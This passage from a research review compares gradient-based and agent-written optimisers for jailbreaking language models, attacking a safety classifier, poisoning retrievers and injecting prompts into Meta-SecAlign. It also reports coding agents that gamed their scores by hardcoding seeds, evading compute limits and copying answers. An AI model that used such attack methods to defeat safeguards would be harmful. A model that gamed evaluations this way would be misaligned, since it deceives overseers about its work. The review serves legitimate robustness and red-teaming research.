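| Mistral | 71 | 80 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama 2 | 35 | 36 | 40 | 41 |
| Vicuna | 83 | 99 | 91 | 97 |

No trigger position was best for every model. An evaluator who used only the usual position would have reported 45 per cent for Qwen2.5, but searching with the trigger placed before the request achieved 60 per cent. On Mistral, the usual position was better by 23 points. Moving a trigger after the search had finished added 16 points in one case on Vicuna and 9 in one case on Mistral, but no more than 6 in the other eight.

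Eddoubi and colleagues correctly conclude that tests at one fixed position underestimate vulnerability, but their "either place" columns also give the attack two attempts instead of one, so those rates could only stay the same or rise. A fairer comparison would have tested a second trigger at the same position, from a GCG run with a different start. Repeating the same input would have added nothing, because the models always chose their most likely next token. GCG runs on the same model vary so much that a second trigger might have helped as much as moving the first.

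Position made a larger difference when triggers moved to another model. Triggers found on Llama 2 by searching with the trigger after the request worked on Vicuna 24 per cent of the time when placed after the request, and 73 per cent of the time when success in either position counted. This was the largest increase in the study, and Vicuna itself seems to be the main reason for it. Triggers from the four other models worked on Vicuna 48 to 54 per cent of the time when the researchers placed them before the request in both the search and the test, but only 15 to 25 per cent when they placed them after it in both.

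Vicuna may refuse less often when unfamiliar tokens come first. Testing random tokens in that position would show how much GCG's search contributed. By contrast, triggers from other models worked on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 at most 5 per cent of the time, even with both positions allowed.

### A model that does not write from left to right

An ordinary (autoregressive) language model generates its reply one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks, called masks. It predicts all the blanks at once, fills in those with the most confident predictions, and repeats this until none are left. Each prediction can use words on both sides of the blank.

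GCG needs the probability of a target reply. An autoregressive model provides it in one pass, as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A diffusion model has no such fixed order. Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, therefore used an estimate for LLaDA, an open diffusion model. It hides a random share t of the target's tokens and measures how well the model restores them:

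estimated loss = average over random masks of [ −(1/t) · Σ log p(hidden token | visible text) ]

Suppose the target is "good morning". If the mask hides only "good", and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the estimate is −2 × log 0.8, or about 0.45. If the mask hides both words, and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, the estimate is about 4.61, even though the trigger is the same. This variation would hide a swap that truly lowers the loss by 0.2 unless the generator averaged over many masks. LLaDA's developers recommend 128, and each one requires a run of the model. Neyroud and Corley found that using fewer saved a lot of time without making the loss more erratic than it already was.

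They also changed the search so that, in most of their attacks, it checked the model's actual replies as it ran and stopped at the first harmful one. One version replaced words in the request instead of adding a trigger. They tested this version and two kinds of added trigger on 50 requests that had not produced harmful replies in their original form.

Editing the request worked much more often than adding a trigger, which mostly failed even when the search started from a trigger found on an autoregressive model. Neyroud and Corley give the success rates only in a chart, but they report that edited requests produced a harmful reply at some point in the search 11 percentage points more often than at the end. In some runs, therefore, the search found a working input but ended on one that failed. In one list of ten candidates, the only successful input had the third-highest loss.

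The limited success in the final experiments was against an easy target, LLaDA's base version, which lacks the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. On the instruction-trained version, attacks were slow and almost always failed. Editing a request can also change what it asks for. *Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) described a GCG attack on LLaDA, with target phrases at several positions in the reply, before Neyroud and Corley, who believed theirs was the first published GCG attack on a diffusion model.

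He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, adapted the model to the algorithm instead, by forcing LLaDA-1.5, a later version, to fill in its reply from left to right. GCG then succeeded on 16 per cent of requests. They compare this with about 50 per cent for Llama-3-8B, a figure from a different study. Words of agreement sometimes appeared early in LLaDA's drafts, but the model often replaced them with a refusal in later steps. A fixed opening is therefore an even less reliable target for LLaDA than for an autoregressive model, which cannot revise what it has already written.

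Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, ran a harmless test that tried to make models answer trivia questions wrongly. They used two pairs of models, each with one diffusion and one autoregressive model of similar size. With triggers of at most eight tokens, GCG lowered accuracy by 0.44 on LLaMA-3-8B and by 0.25 on Qwen2.5-7B, the two autoregressive models. On the diffusion models, an adapted version of GCG lowered Dream-7B's accuracy by only 0.05, and LLaDA-8B's accuracy rose by 0.02.

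The diffusion models had less accuracy to lose, since they answered about 19 and 22 per cent of unaltered trivia questions correctly in the study's main test, compared with 55 and 40 per cent for their autoregressive partners. But the search was also visibly going wrong. The loss jumped up and down instead of rising steadily, even though the gradients were about as large as on the autoregressive models, or larger.

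Yadav and colleagues attribute the erratic loss to how diffusion models are trained. But their generator computed each gradient from a single random mask, so some of the noise came from the attack. Pintor and colleagues showed that randomness can defeat PGD on images in the same way. Averaging over more masks might have produced a useful gradient, but it would have taken much more computation. Yadav and colleagues claim only that the models resist short triggers and small budgets, and they cite an attack designed for diffusion models that succeeds nearly 100 per cent of the time.

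### Algorithm, model or measurement

The gap between the phrase check and GPT-4o comes from how success is measured, because changing the judge does not change what a model wrote. Some of the gain from trying a trigger in two places also comes from measurement, because only the better of the two attempts is counted.

Most of the spread across the five 7-billion-parameter models must come from the models, because Eddoubi and colleagues used the same algorithm, requests and judge on all of them. The best position to search also depends on the model, but GCG has no rule for choosing it. An evaluator has to pick one position or run two searches, so position is another setting that someone can tune to a familiar model.

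GCG's poor results on diffusion models are at least partly due to the algorithm itself. Its objective is no longer quick to compute exactly, and a lower estimate of it often doesn't correspond to a more harmful reply. The higher success on coding prompts can't yet be attributed to any one cause, because the requests and the definition of success both changed.

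## Fourteen text optimisers compared at equal compute in two domains

When two studies use different algorithms, prompts and judges, nobody can tell which of these caused a difference in success. Ben-Tov and Sharif released TROPT in June 2026 partly to solve this problem. TROPT separates an attack into a model, a loss, inputs and an optimiser, which does the searching, so a researcher can change the optimiser and keep the rest constant. Ben-Tov and Sharif used it to compare 14 optimisers on chat models, then repeated the comparison on embedding models, which search engines use to match documents with queries.

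### The design

Seven of the optimisers, including GCG, use gradients to choose token swaps. Two, GBDA and PEZ, search over continuous values and convert the result into tokens. The other five need no gradients and try random changes or build the trigger one token at a time, using tokens with high probability under a language model.

Each optimiser attacked four open chat models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. With 15 harmful instructions and three random seeds per model, every optimiser ran on the same 180 tasks. All started from random triggers of the same length and minimised the same loss, the negative log-probability of a response opening that agrees to the request.

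Each run could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly the number in one GCG run as Zou and colleagues designed it. AttackBench instead counts passes through the network, which would treat a pass through a small model as equal to one through a large model. The limit includes the operations of the second language model that one TROPT optimiser calls. BEAST and AdvDecoding use less than a tenth of the limit because they build the trigger token by token and stop when it is complete.

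Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly kept the settings from the original papers. They used some of GCG's settings for two older optimisers and reduced the number of candidates for a third to save computation, but they did not tune any optimiser to a particular model. Their comparison therefore comes close to meeting the definition of generality, which requires a fresh run with unchanged settings.

They also rewrote the optimisers to fit TROPT, which could have introduced faults like those AttackBench found in image attacks. They compared their version of GCG with nanoGCG, a popular implementation, on 45 tasks with identical settings. The average final loss was 0.60 for TROPT and 0.63 for nanoGCG, and TROPT's was lower on 25 tasks, so the two are practically equivalent. They report this check only for GCG.

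### Mean rank and the critical difference

Some instructions and models are much harder than others, so a few difficult tasks could dominate an average loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore rank the optimisers on each task by the lowest loss they reached, and average the ranks. Here is an invented example with three optimisers and four tasks:

| Task | Loss for A | Loss for B | Loss for C | Ranks (A, B, C) |
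|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 1, 2, 3 |

The mean ranks are 1.25 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.75 for C. C's very poor result on task 4 affects its mean rank no more than its slightly poor result on task 2 does.

Chance alone could produce differences like these on so few tasks. The Nemenyi test, a standard test for comparing several methods, gives the smallest gap in mean rank that counts as statistically significant:

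critical difference = q · √( k(k + 1) / (6N) )

Here k is the number of optimisers, N is the number of tasks, and q is a constant that depends on k and the significance level. In the example, q is 2.34 at the 5 per cent level and the critical difference is about 1.66, so even the gap of 1.5 between A and C is not significant. If the same mean ranks came from 40 tasks, the critical difference would be about 0.52, and all three gaps would be significant.

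With 14 optimisers and 180 tasks, the critical difference is 1.48. The table gives approximate mean ranks for the leading optimisers and for RAL, the best gradient-free optimiser.

| Optimiser | How it differs from GCG | Candidates checked per step, compared with GCG | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Samples candidates slightly differently | A quarter | 3 |
| MAC | Smooths the gradient with momentum | Half | 3.5 |
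| GCG | | | 4.5 |
| RAL | Follows PAL, but random numbers replace the gradient | A sixteenth | 5 |

HotFlip did significantly worse than every other optimiser. GBDA, PEZ and the two that build triggers token by token also did badly. PAL was significantly better than GCG, but MAC was not significantly different from either. PAL and MAC check fewer candidates per step than GCG, so they can take more steps within the same compute limit. Some of their advantage may come from the extra steps rather than from their changes to the search rule.

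PAL's lead over GCG is barely statistically significant. The test treats the 180 tasks as independent, although they come from only 15 instructions and four models. Treating the three seeds as repeats of one task would leave 60 tasks and raise the critical difference to about 2.6. PAL's lead would then not be significant, unless averaging over the seeds also widened it. The evidence that HotFlip performs poorly is much stronger than the evidence that PAL is better than GCG.

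### Three checks on the ranking

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of optimisers and d is the difference between an optimiser's positions in the two rankings. ρ is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If two rankings of five optimisers differ only in that the second and third swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

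Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their main ranking with rankings that used judged success, less computation or embedding models. The last column below uses the formula above to convert each correlation into a typical (root-mean-square) change in position. This change would be about 5.7 places for two unrelated rankings of 14 optimisers.

| Ranking compared with the main one | ρ | Typical change in position |
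|---|---|---|
| Judged harmfulness of the replies | 0.90 | 1.8 places |
| A third of the compute budget | 0.98 | 0.8 places |
| A tenth of the budget | 0.91 | 1.7 places |
| A thirtieth of the budget | 0.58 | 3.7 places |
| Loss on embedding models | 0.94 | 1.4 places |

The first check matters because a low loss does not guarantee a harmful reply, as the work on mismatched objectives showed. A model called StrongReject scored the replies, and optimisers with lower losses generally had higher scores. The correlation is between averages for whole optimisers, so the loss may not reliably predict whether a particular trigger works.

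The ranking of the optimisers changed considerably at the smallest budget. PAL was first and HotFlip last at every budget, but BEAST and AdvDecoding ranked higher with less compute because they reach a fairly low loss quickly and then stop improving. The results for smaller budgets come from earlier points in the same runs, so some agreement between the rankings at different budgets is likely. The results also don't show what would happen with a larger budget, which a developer testing an important model might well have.

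The third check, on corpus poisoning, is the most direct test of generality. In this attack, an attacker adds documents to a collection so that a search engine returns them for chosen queries. An embedding model turns each query and document into a list of numbers, and the engine returns the documents whose lists are most similar to the query's. The optimisers searched for tokens that, added to a passage, would make its list more similar to the average list for queries on one topic. Four embedding models, eight topics and three seeds gave 96 tasks. The optimisers kept the settings used on the chat models, although the triggers were longer and the compute limit differed by model.

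PAL, MAC and GCG led again, with mean ranks of 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14. They ranked above GASLITE, which Ben-Tov and Sharif had themselves designed to attack search systems, though GASLITE also ran with the settings from the chat-model comparison. With fewer tasks, the critical difference rose to 2.03, so PAL was not significantly better than GCG here. The ranking by loss had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking by how often the passage reached the top ten results on queries that the optimisers had not used.

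Optimisers can rank the same in two domains but succeed far less often in one of them. If three optimisers succeed on 90, 60 and 30 per cent of tasks in one domain and on 9, 6 and 3 per cent in another, the rank correlation is 1, even though each succeeds only a tenth as often in the second domain. An evaluator can use the ranking to decide which optimiser to try first on a new kind of model, but not to predict how often it will succeed or to judge whether a failure means that the model is robust.

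Ben-Tov and Sharif also applied individual optimisers to new tasks without comparing them with others. They adapted a random-search optimiser designed for chat models to attack an OpenAI embedding model that reveals only its outputs, and used GASLITE on an open model. Ten passages in a collection of eight million were enough for at least one to appear in the top ten results for 72 to 76 per cent of held-out queries. In a harmless example, GCG found text prompts that made an image generator produce pictures resembling target pictures. These small case studies show that these optimisers can work on these tasks, but not that others would have done worse.

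### What the gradient contributes

RAL replaces the gradient with random numbers, yet its mean rank is close to GCG's and the difference is not significant. This doesn't establish that the gradient contributes almost nothing, because RAL checks 32 candidates per step and GCG checks 512. The comparison therefore changes the number of steps as well as the source of the candidates.

A hypothetical example shows how much the number of steps can matter. If 2 per cent of random swaps lower the loss, a batch of 32 contains at least one useful swap about 48 per cent of the time. Sixteen such batches use the same compute as one batch of 512 and yield seven or eight improvements on average. If 10 per cent of the swaps on a gradient-based shortlist are useful, one batch of 512 contains about 51 of them, but the optimiser can make only the best one in that step. That single improvement will probably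 be larger than any of the random ones, but it may be smaller than their total.

The optimiser most similar to RAL is PAL, which uses the same algorithm with real gradients. PAL's mean rank is about two places better, a significant difference, so the gradient probably helps. But even these two differ in batch size, with PAL checking four times as many candidates per step.

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tested how accurate the gradient has to be. They replaced the backward pass with a prediction based on the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its middle layers produces during an ordinary forward pass:

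predicted gradient = A · hidden state + b

The researchers fitted the matrix A and the vector b by linear regression on examples whose true gradients they had computed. Their version of GCG uses the predicted gradient only to produce the shortlists, then computes the true loss for each sampled swap, as standard GCG does.

The comparison of exact and predicted gradients used 320 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, two public collections used to test chat models. The control was one random trigger per request, without any search. Success rates are in per cent.

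| Model | Requests | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient | Random trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 49.4 | 50.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | JailbreakBench | 60.0 | 69.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | HarmBench | 17.2 | 19.4 | 8.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | JailbreakBench | 21.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 |

The confidence intervals for exact and predicted gradients overlap in every row, so the predicted gradient was about as effective as the exact one. On a third model, Qwen3-4B, neither version succeeded more than 5 per cent of the time. The searches ran for only 25 steps, and longer ones might show a difference.

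The random trigger shows that arbitrary tokens are not enough, but it doesn't show how much the gradient alone helps, because it removes both the gradient and the re-check of candidates against the true loss. Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The missing control is GCG with random shortlists and the same number of re-checks. RAL is closer to this control, as the next table shows.

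| Source of candidates | Candidates re-checked with the true loss | No re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | GCG, MAC, PAL | HotFlip |
| Predicted gradient | GCG with predicted gradients | |
| Random choice | RAL | Random trigger |

For these optimisers, re-checking candidate swaps appears to matter more than having gradients. HotFlip came last in the TROPT comparison despite having exact gradients. It makes the swap it estimates to be best without re-checking it. RAL, which re-checks its candidates but has no gradients, nearly matched GCG.

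A second experiment by Ciosek and colleagues supports this. They used PGD to adjust the numbers that a language model receives for each token, much as one would adjust pixels. PGD follows every gradient without checking alternatives. After ten steps on the HarmBench requests, it succeeded 72.1 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5-3B with exact gradients but only 18.7 per cent with predicted ones. On Llama-2-7B the rates were 49.3 and 15.4 per cent. The researchers suspect that prediction errors accumulate over the steps. GCG can discard bad suggestions, which would explain why predicted gradients hurt its performance much less. However, the two experiments used differently trained predictors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

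Gradient prediction made GCG about 1.5 to 3 times faster but less general. Ciosek and colleagues train each predictor for one model, layer, objective and type of prompt, and warn that changing any of these may require a new predictor. In one test with an attack on token embeddings, training took up to about 260 seconds, and the method saved time overall only after roughly 1,300 to 2,100 attacks. An evaluator who moves to a new model may have to repeat this training.

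### Credit that belongs to the rest of the recipe

Ben-Tov and Sharif next kept the optimiser constant and changed the rest of the attack, which they call the recipe. They ran MAC on Gemma-3-12B with eight modifications from earlier papers, one at a time. For each modification, they built 45 triggers and tested each on 100 held-out instructions. They define a trigger's universality as its average StrongReject score over these instructions.

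Four of the modifications kept the usual target string and either changed the loss or added a term to it, with no consistent gain. Changing the target string helped much more. Median universality rose by more than 1.5 times when the researchers replaced the standard opening with the one that a copy of Gemma, modified to stop refusing, gave to the same request. This fits the earlier finding that a fixed opening can be a poor guide to what the model says next. Starting the search from a handwritten text instead of random tokens more than doubled the median, but the results varied much more between runs.

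The highest scores came from a handwritten template that replaces the usual layout of instruction and trigger. Every trigger built with it had a universality above 60 per cent. To find out how much of this came from the search, the researchers tested a fixed, meaningless trigger, which scored 72 per cent inside the template and 2 per cent without it. In the main experiment, optimised triggers improved on the template alone by at most about 6 points. When the researchers instead built each trigger on ten instructions at once, two of the recipes that included the template scored below the template alone.

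A paper that introduced a new optimiser with this template could therefore report a success rate of nearly 80 per cent, even though the search had added only a few percentage points. Subtracting the model's success rate without a trigger, as Meade and colleagues did, would not reveal this unless the baseline also used the template. To measure what the optimiser contributes, an evaluator has to run the full attack without the search, and again with an older optimiser in place of the new one.

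The parts of a recipe can also affect one another. Two of the modified losses did worse than the base recipe when the researchers built each trigger on one instruction, but reached about 1.5 times its median when they used ten. A modification tested by itself on one recipe may therefore have a different effect in another. All these results come from a single model, so the modifications could also rank differently on other models.

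### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared search methods on three kinds of text-scoring model. A retriever finds passages that may answer a query, a reranker reads each passage together with the query and ranks the passages, and a reward model scores a chat model's replies during training. Success is easier to define here than for attacks that try to elicit harmful replies. An attack on a retriever or reranker succeeds when an irrelevant passage ranks first, and an attack on a reward model succeeds when a reply that people rejected scores higher than the one they chose.

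The researchers used three ways to propose edits: simple changes to characters and words, token swaps guided by the gradient, and swaps suggested by a language model that predicts missing words. They combined each with the same search, which scores up to 256 candidates per step, keeps the best and stops after 512 steps. The gradient-guided method uses HotFlip's estimate but, unlike HotFlip in TROPT, re-checks its candidates. The table shows the average number of steps to success, with failed attacks counted as 512.

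| Model under attack | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 |
| Reranker | 122 | 61.8 | 87.6 |
| Reward model | 97.9 | 93.8 | 48.6 |

All three methods carried over to all three models, with success rates of at least 93 per cent, but their ranking by speed changed. Gradient-guided swaps were the fastest method on the retriever and the reranker, but on the reward model they took almost twice as many steps as swaps suggested by a language model.

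Every method re-checked the same number of candidates per step, so these results also help to show what the gradient contributes. Gradient-guided swaps needed about a quarter as many steps as simple edits on the retriever, half as many on the reranker, and nearly as many on the reward model. The value of the gradient therefore seems to depend heavily on the model. This is not a clean test either, because changing a character and replacing a token are different kinds of edit. There was also only one main model of each kind, and the models ranged from about 110 million to 3 billion parameters, so size or architecture may explain the differences better than the model's role does.

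Training against one attack could also change which attack was faster. After Tamber and colleagues trained the reranker to resist gradient-guided swaps, that attack needed an average of 178 steps, up from 61.8. Swaps suggested by a language model were now faster, at 111 steps, up from 87.6. A test that used only gradient-guided swaps would have overstated how much the training had helped. The training gave no protection against attacks that insert an unrelated sentence into a passage, which succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time before training and 21.8 per cent afterwards.

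The budget also affected how much training appeared to help. With fewer candidates and at most 128 steps, a retriever trained to resist simple edits looked far more robust than the untrained one, but this advantage shrank under the full search.

### Limits of the TROPT comparison

TROPT covers only algorithms that search directly over tokens. It leaves out attacks in which one language model writes prompts for another, or learns to write them through reinforcement learning, so the best of the 14 optimisers is not necessarily the strongest attack available. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not tune the optimisers for each model. They leave that to future work, along with more domains and other measures of performance. Not tuning is the right choice for a test of generality, but an optimiser that ranked low might do much better after tuning.

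The two domains are also alike in that the optimiser could read the model's weights, add a short trigger at a fixed position and minimise a smooth loss that it could compute exactly. GCG has had trouble without such a loss, as on diffusion language models. The correlation of 0.94 is therefore weak evidence of how the ranking would change for a model whose loss is noisy or whose defences block the gradient.

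Both sets of tasks are now public leaderboards where researchers can submit new optimisers. Ben-Tov and Sharif have added their own, McPAL, which combines PAL's search settings with MAC's momentum. It came first in both domains, with mean ranks of 3.26 on the chat models and 2.27 on the embedding models, but its lead over PAL and MAC was not significant in either. Adding McPAL worsened PAL's mean rank on the embedding models from 2.31 to 2.94, because an optimiser drops one place on each task where a new competitor reaches a lower loss. The difference of 0.63 means that McPAL must have beaten PAL on about 63 per cent of those tasks. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose McPAL's parts after seeing which optimisers did best on these leaderboards, so its results there are not held-out evidence of generality.

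## Algorithms written by AI agents on one task and tested on another

Ben-Tov and Sharif combined parts of the best-scoring optimisers once, for McPAL. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs with little supervision, can do this a hundred times. In *Claudini*, released in March 2026 and later revised, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave coding agents 33 published attack algorithms and asked them to write better ones.

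Each round of this process keeps whichever algorithm scores best on the development task, so the final algorithm may work well on that task and few others. The researchers therefore tested the agents' algorithms on new targets, new models and a different task.

### One round of the loop

In most runs, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had the code and results of the published methods, and a program that measured a method's average loss on the development targets. In each round, the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new attack generator, ran it on a computing cluster and noted what to try next. In later rounds, it could build on the generators it had already written.

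The agent wrote algorithms rather than adversarial inputs, unlike the agents in an earlier benchmark, which attacked image defences one at a time. Each algorithm had to search for a separate trigger for every target, always with the same trigger length and compute budget. The researchers did not limit how much text an agent could generate. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 260 million tokens and took about 19 minutes per experiment.

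The researchers still played a small part. They decided when to change the development model and could step in if an agent got stuck or began to exploit the score.

### Why the targets were random

The usual target is an opening phrase that agrees to a request, and an algorithm developed on this target can come to depend on what the phrase means. For instance, some published methods give extra weight to the phrase's first word.

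Panfilov and colleagues instead used sequences of ten random tokens as targets, so a generator can't rely on what the model was already likely to output. Even a weak generator could make a model output "pepper" after "salt and", for example, because that word is already likely.

The prompt consisted only of a 15-token trigger. Each attack could use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, a third of the limit in the TROPT comparison. The agent worked on five targets, using Qwen-2.5-7B for experiments 1 to 19, Llama-2-7B for experiments 20 to 63 and Gemma-7B for the rest. The researchers switched models when progress stalled, to encourage improvements that did not depend on one model.

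The choice of task also affected the published methods. The researchers removed parts that only make sense for harmful requests, such as penalties for typical refusal words. The sampled-replies version of GCG normally uses a judge to score each reply, and they replaced that score with the share of target tokens the reply reproduces. Sampled replies will rarely contain random target tokens, which probably explains why this method finished near the bottom, although it had clearly beaten ordinary GCG on chat models. Panfilov and colleagues warn that a method that does poorly on random targets is not necessarily weak. GBDA and PEZ also did badly, as they had in the comparison by Ben-Tov and Sharif.

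### Tuned baselines and new models

An algorithm that an agent has adjusted for a hundred rounds has an advantage over a published method with its original settings. The researchers therefore tuned the 25 best published methods with Optuna, a program that tries different settings, using the results of earlier trials to guide later ones. Optuna ran 100 trials for each method, all on Qwen.

Optuna kept finding settings with a lower loss on the development targets, but the loss on held-out targets stopped improving. Its best configuration, for a GCG variant called I-GCG, had a loss of 1.41 during tuning and 2.24 on held-out targets for the same model. Picking the best of many noisy results can produce such a gap even if no setting is better than another. If 100 settings all had a true loss of 2.0 and chance shifted each measured loss by about 0.5, the lowest measured loss would be about 0.75.

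The agent's results also got worse on new targets. On Qwen, its best development loss was 0.12, and its version 82 had a held-out loss of 0.27, still far below that of any tuned baseline.

The table gives average losses on held-out targets. The agent did not use the two models marked as new, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, during development.

| Method | Qwen | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 (new) | Llama 3 (new) | Average |
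|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, original settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| ADC, original settings | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| Agent's version 15 | 0.63 | 4.39 | 3.11 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1.88 |
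| Agent's version 53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

If these losses are averages per token, as seems likely from their size, the model typically gave each target token a probability of about 76 per cent at a loss of 0.27 and about 1 per cent at a loss of 4.49.

Versions 53 and 82 have the lowest averages, and both did much better on Llama-3-8B than any published method, but older algorithms did better on two other models. On Llama-2-7B, version 82 was slightly worse than GCG with its original settings and clearly worse than tuned GCG, even though the agent had run 44 experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, the untuned ADC method beat all the agent's versions in the table.

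ADC is also the clearest example of an algorithm tuned to one setting. Tuning it on Qwen lowered its loss there from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised its loss on the other four models. But nine of the 12 tuned configurations tested on all five models had a lower average loss than the original settings.

Tuning alone lowered GCG's average to that of the second-best untuned method. A new algorithm that beats GCG only at GCG's original settings may therefore offer no improvement over tuning GCG. Panfilov and colleagues ask designers to compare new attacks with tuned baselines, or to tune both equally.

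The agent had three development models, while Optuna had only Qwen. The extra models probably explain little of the agent's better results, because it wrote version 15 while still working on Qwen alone, and that version's average of 1.88 is almost as low as those of the later versions. The agent also had the advantage of being able to combine methods, whereas Optuna could only change the numerical settings within one.

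### A run developed on one request

In a separate experiment, the researchers attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that decides whether a message breaks a safety policy. They tried to make it label a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single request, in two independent runs. The researchers then tested the algorithms on 40 held-out requests.

| Method | Loss on the development request | Loss on held-out requests | Success on held-out requests |
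|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Agent, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |
| Agent, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |

All three published methods did better than the agent's on the development request. On the held-out requests the order almost reversed. TAO went from first to last, and the rank correlation between the two columns of losses was −0.8.

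I-GCG's loss on the development request was a very poor guide to its average loss on the 40 others. That request may have been easy for I-GCG. The large gap doesn't necessarily mean that somebody fitted the algorithm to the request, since its designers published it in 2024.

The success rates for the agent's methods are probably somewhat too high. The researchers report the version with the highest success rate from each run, so they used the held-out requests both to choose that version and to measure it. The same applies to I-GCG, which is the best of 33 published methods. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the agent's methods succeeded on 30 and 32 of the 40 requests in two separate runs, while I-GCG succeeded on only 19.

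### How agents gamed the score

The first of these runs produced 189 versions, about half of which exploited the score instead of improving the search. The agent's best legitimate development loss was about 1.19, with a much smaller compute budget than in the table above. It then found two ways around the rules.

The first used the random seed, a number that determines a search's starting tokens. The agent tried many seeds on the development request, wrote the best one into its algorithm and tuned the settings to suit it. This lowered the loss to 0.602. That seed would be no better than any other on a different request.

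The second evaded the compute budget by starting each run from the trigger that the previous run had found. Each run stayed within its limit, but together the runs used many times that amount. The loss fell to 0.028. This gain would disappear too on a new request, which has no earlier trigger to start from. Panfilov and colleagues marked these versions as gaming and left them out of the reported results.

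Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) saw similar behaviour on a harmless task in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*. They asked two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write a program that uses an error-prone transcript to identify which Quran verses a person has recited. Each agent made three attempts to lower an error score on a set of recordings it could see.

Codex's average score was 0.007 and Claude Code's was 0.078, where lower is better. But each of Codex's three programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers copied from the answers, while Claude Code's programs contained none.

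The researchers repeated the experiment with a held-out test set. They told the agents about it, removed the expected answers from the error reports and isolated the runs, because agents had been reading the work of parallel runs. Neither agent memorised answers this time, and the gap on the visible recordings disappeared. On held-out recordings, Codex's programs had an error of 0.085 in recognising and splitting the verses, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code's. Codex had cheated more earlier, but its programs generalised better, at least on those two parts of the score. Askarbekuly and colleagues note that they made all the changes at once, so they can't tell which one stopped the memorising.

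### From random tokens to prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material a language model reads, such as an email or a web page. Meta-SecAlign is a family of open models trained to follow the user and ignore such instructions. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and is based on Meta's Llama 3.3.

Panfilov and colleagues ran the algorithms from the random-target experiment on Meta-SecAlign without developing them further. They used 50 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a collection of ordinary requests such as rewriting an email. The text given to the model with each request also contained a planted instruction to print the word "Hacked", followed by the trigger. An attack succeeded if the model printed that word. The budget was 10¹⁷ operations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 10¹⁸ for the 70-billion-parameter version.

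On the larger model, the agent's version 82 succeeded on all 50 instructions, while the best tuned baseline succeeded on 41. If the two methods were equally good, there would be only about a 1 in 256 chance that the same method would succeed on all nine instructions where their results differed. On the smaller model, agent-written algorithms also beat every baseline, including the tuned ones.

Version 82 is a fair choice for this comparison because it already had the joint lowest average loss on random targets. Version 63 also succeeded on all 50 instructions, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers included it in their evaluation on random targets after it had done well on Meta-SecAlign, not because of its development score.

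### A shortcut that new targets could not expose

The random-target task had a loophole because a 15-token trigger has room for all ten tokens of the target and a five-token instruction to repeat them. The researchers knew about this. They made the trigger longer than the target so that every target would have a solution, such as a request to repeat it.

Only GPT-5.5 found this strategy. Its version 13 (unrelated to Claude's version 13) had a loss of 0.04 on held-out random targets, the lowest of any method. But on the prompt-injection task, it did worse than the best tuned baseline.

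Testing on more random targets would not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm doesn't memorise particular targets. If the target is "gravel seven violin", it produces "repeat gravel seven violin", and for the next target it just swaps in the new words. This works for every target that fits inside the trigger, and it would also work on any new model that follows requests to repeat text.

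Testing on held-out examples shows whether an algorithm depends on details of the development examples, but not whether it depends on something all the examples share. The word clues in SNLI caused a similar problem, since triggers that exploited them also worked on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

The shortcut of asking the model to repeat the target word was unlikely to help with prompt injection, because the planted text already told the model to print the word and the model had been trained to ignore such instructions. The algorithm therefore had to search well enough to find something less obvious. Random targets longer than the trigger would also have blocked the shortcut, but some of them might have no solution, so an evaluator could not tell whether a failure came from a weak search or an impossible target.

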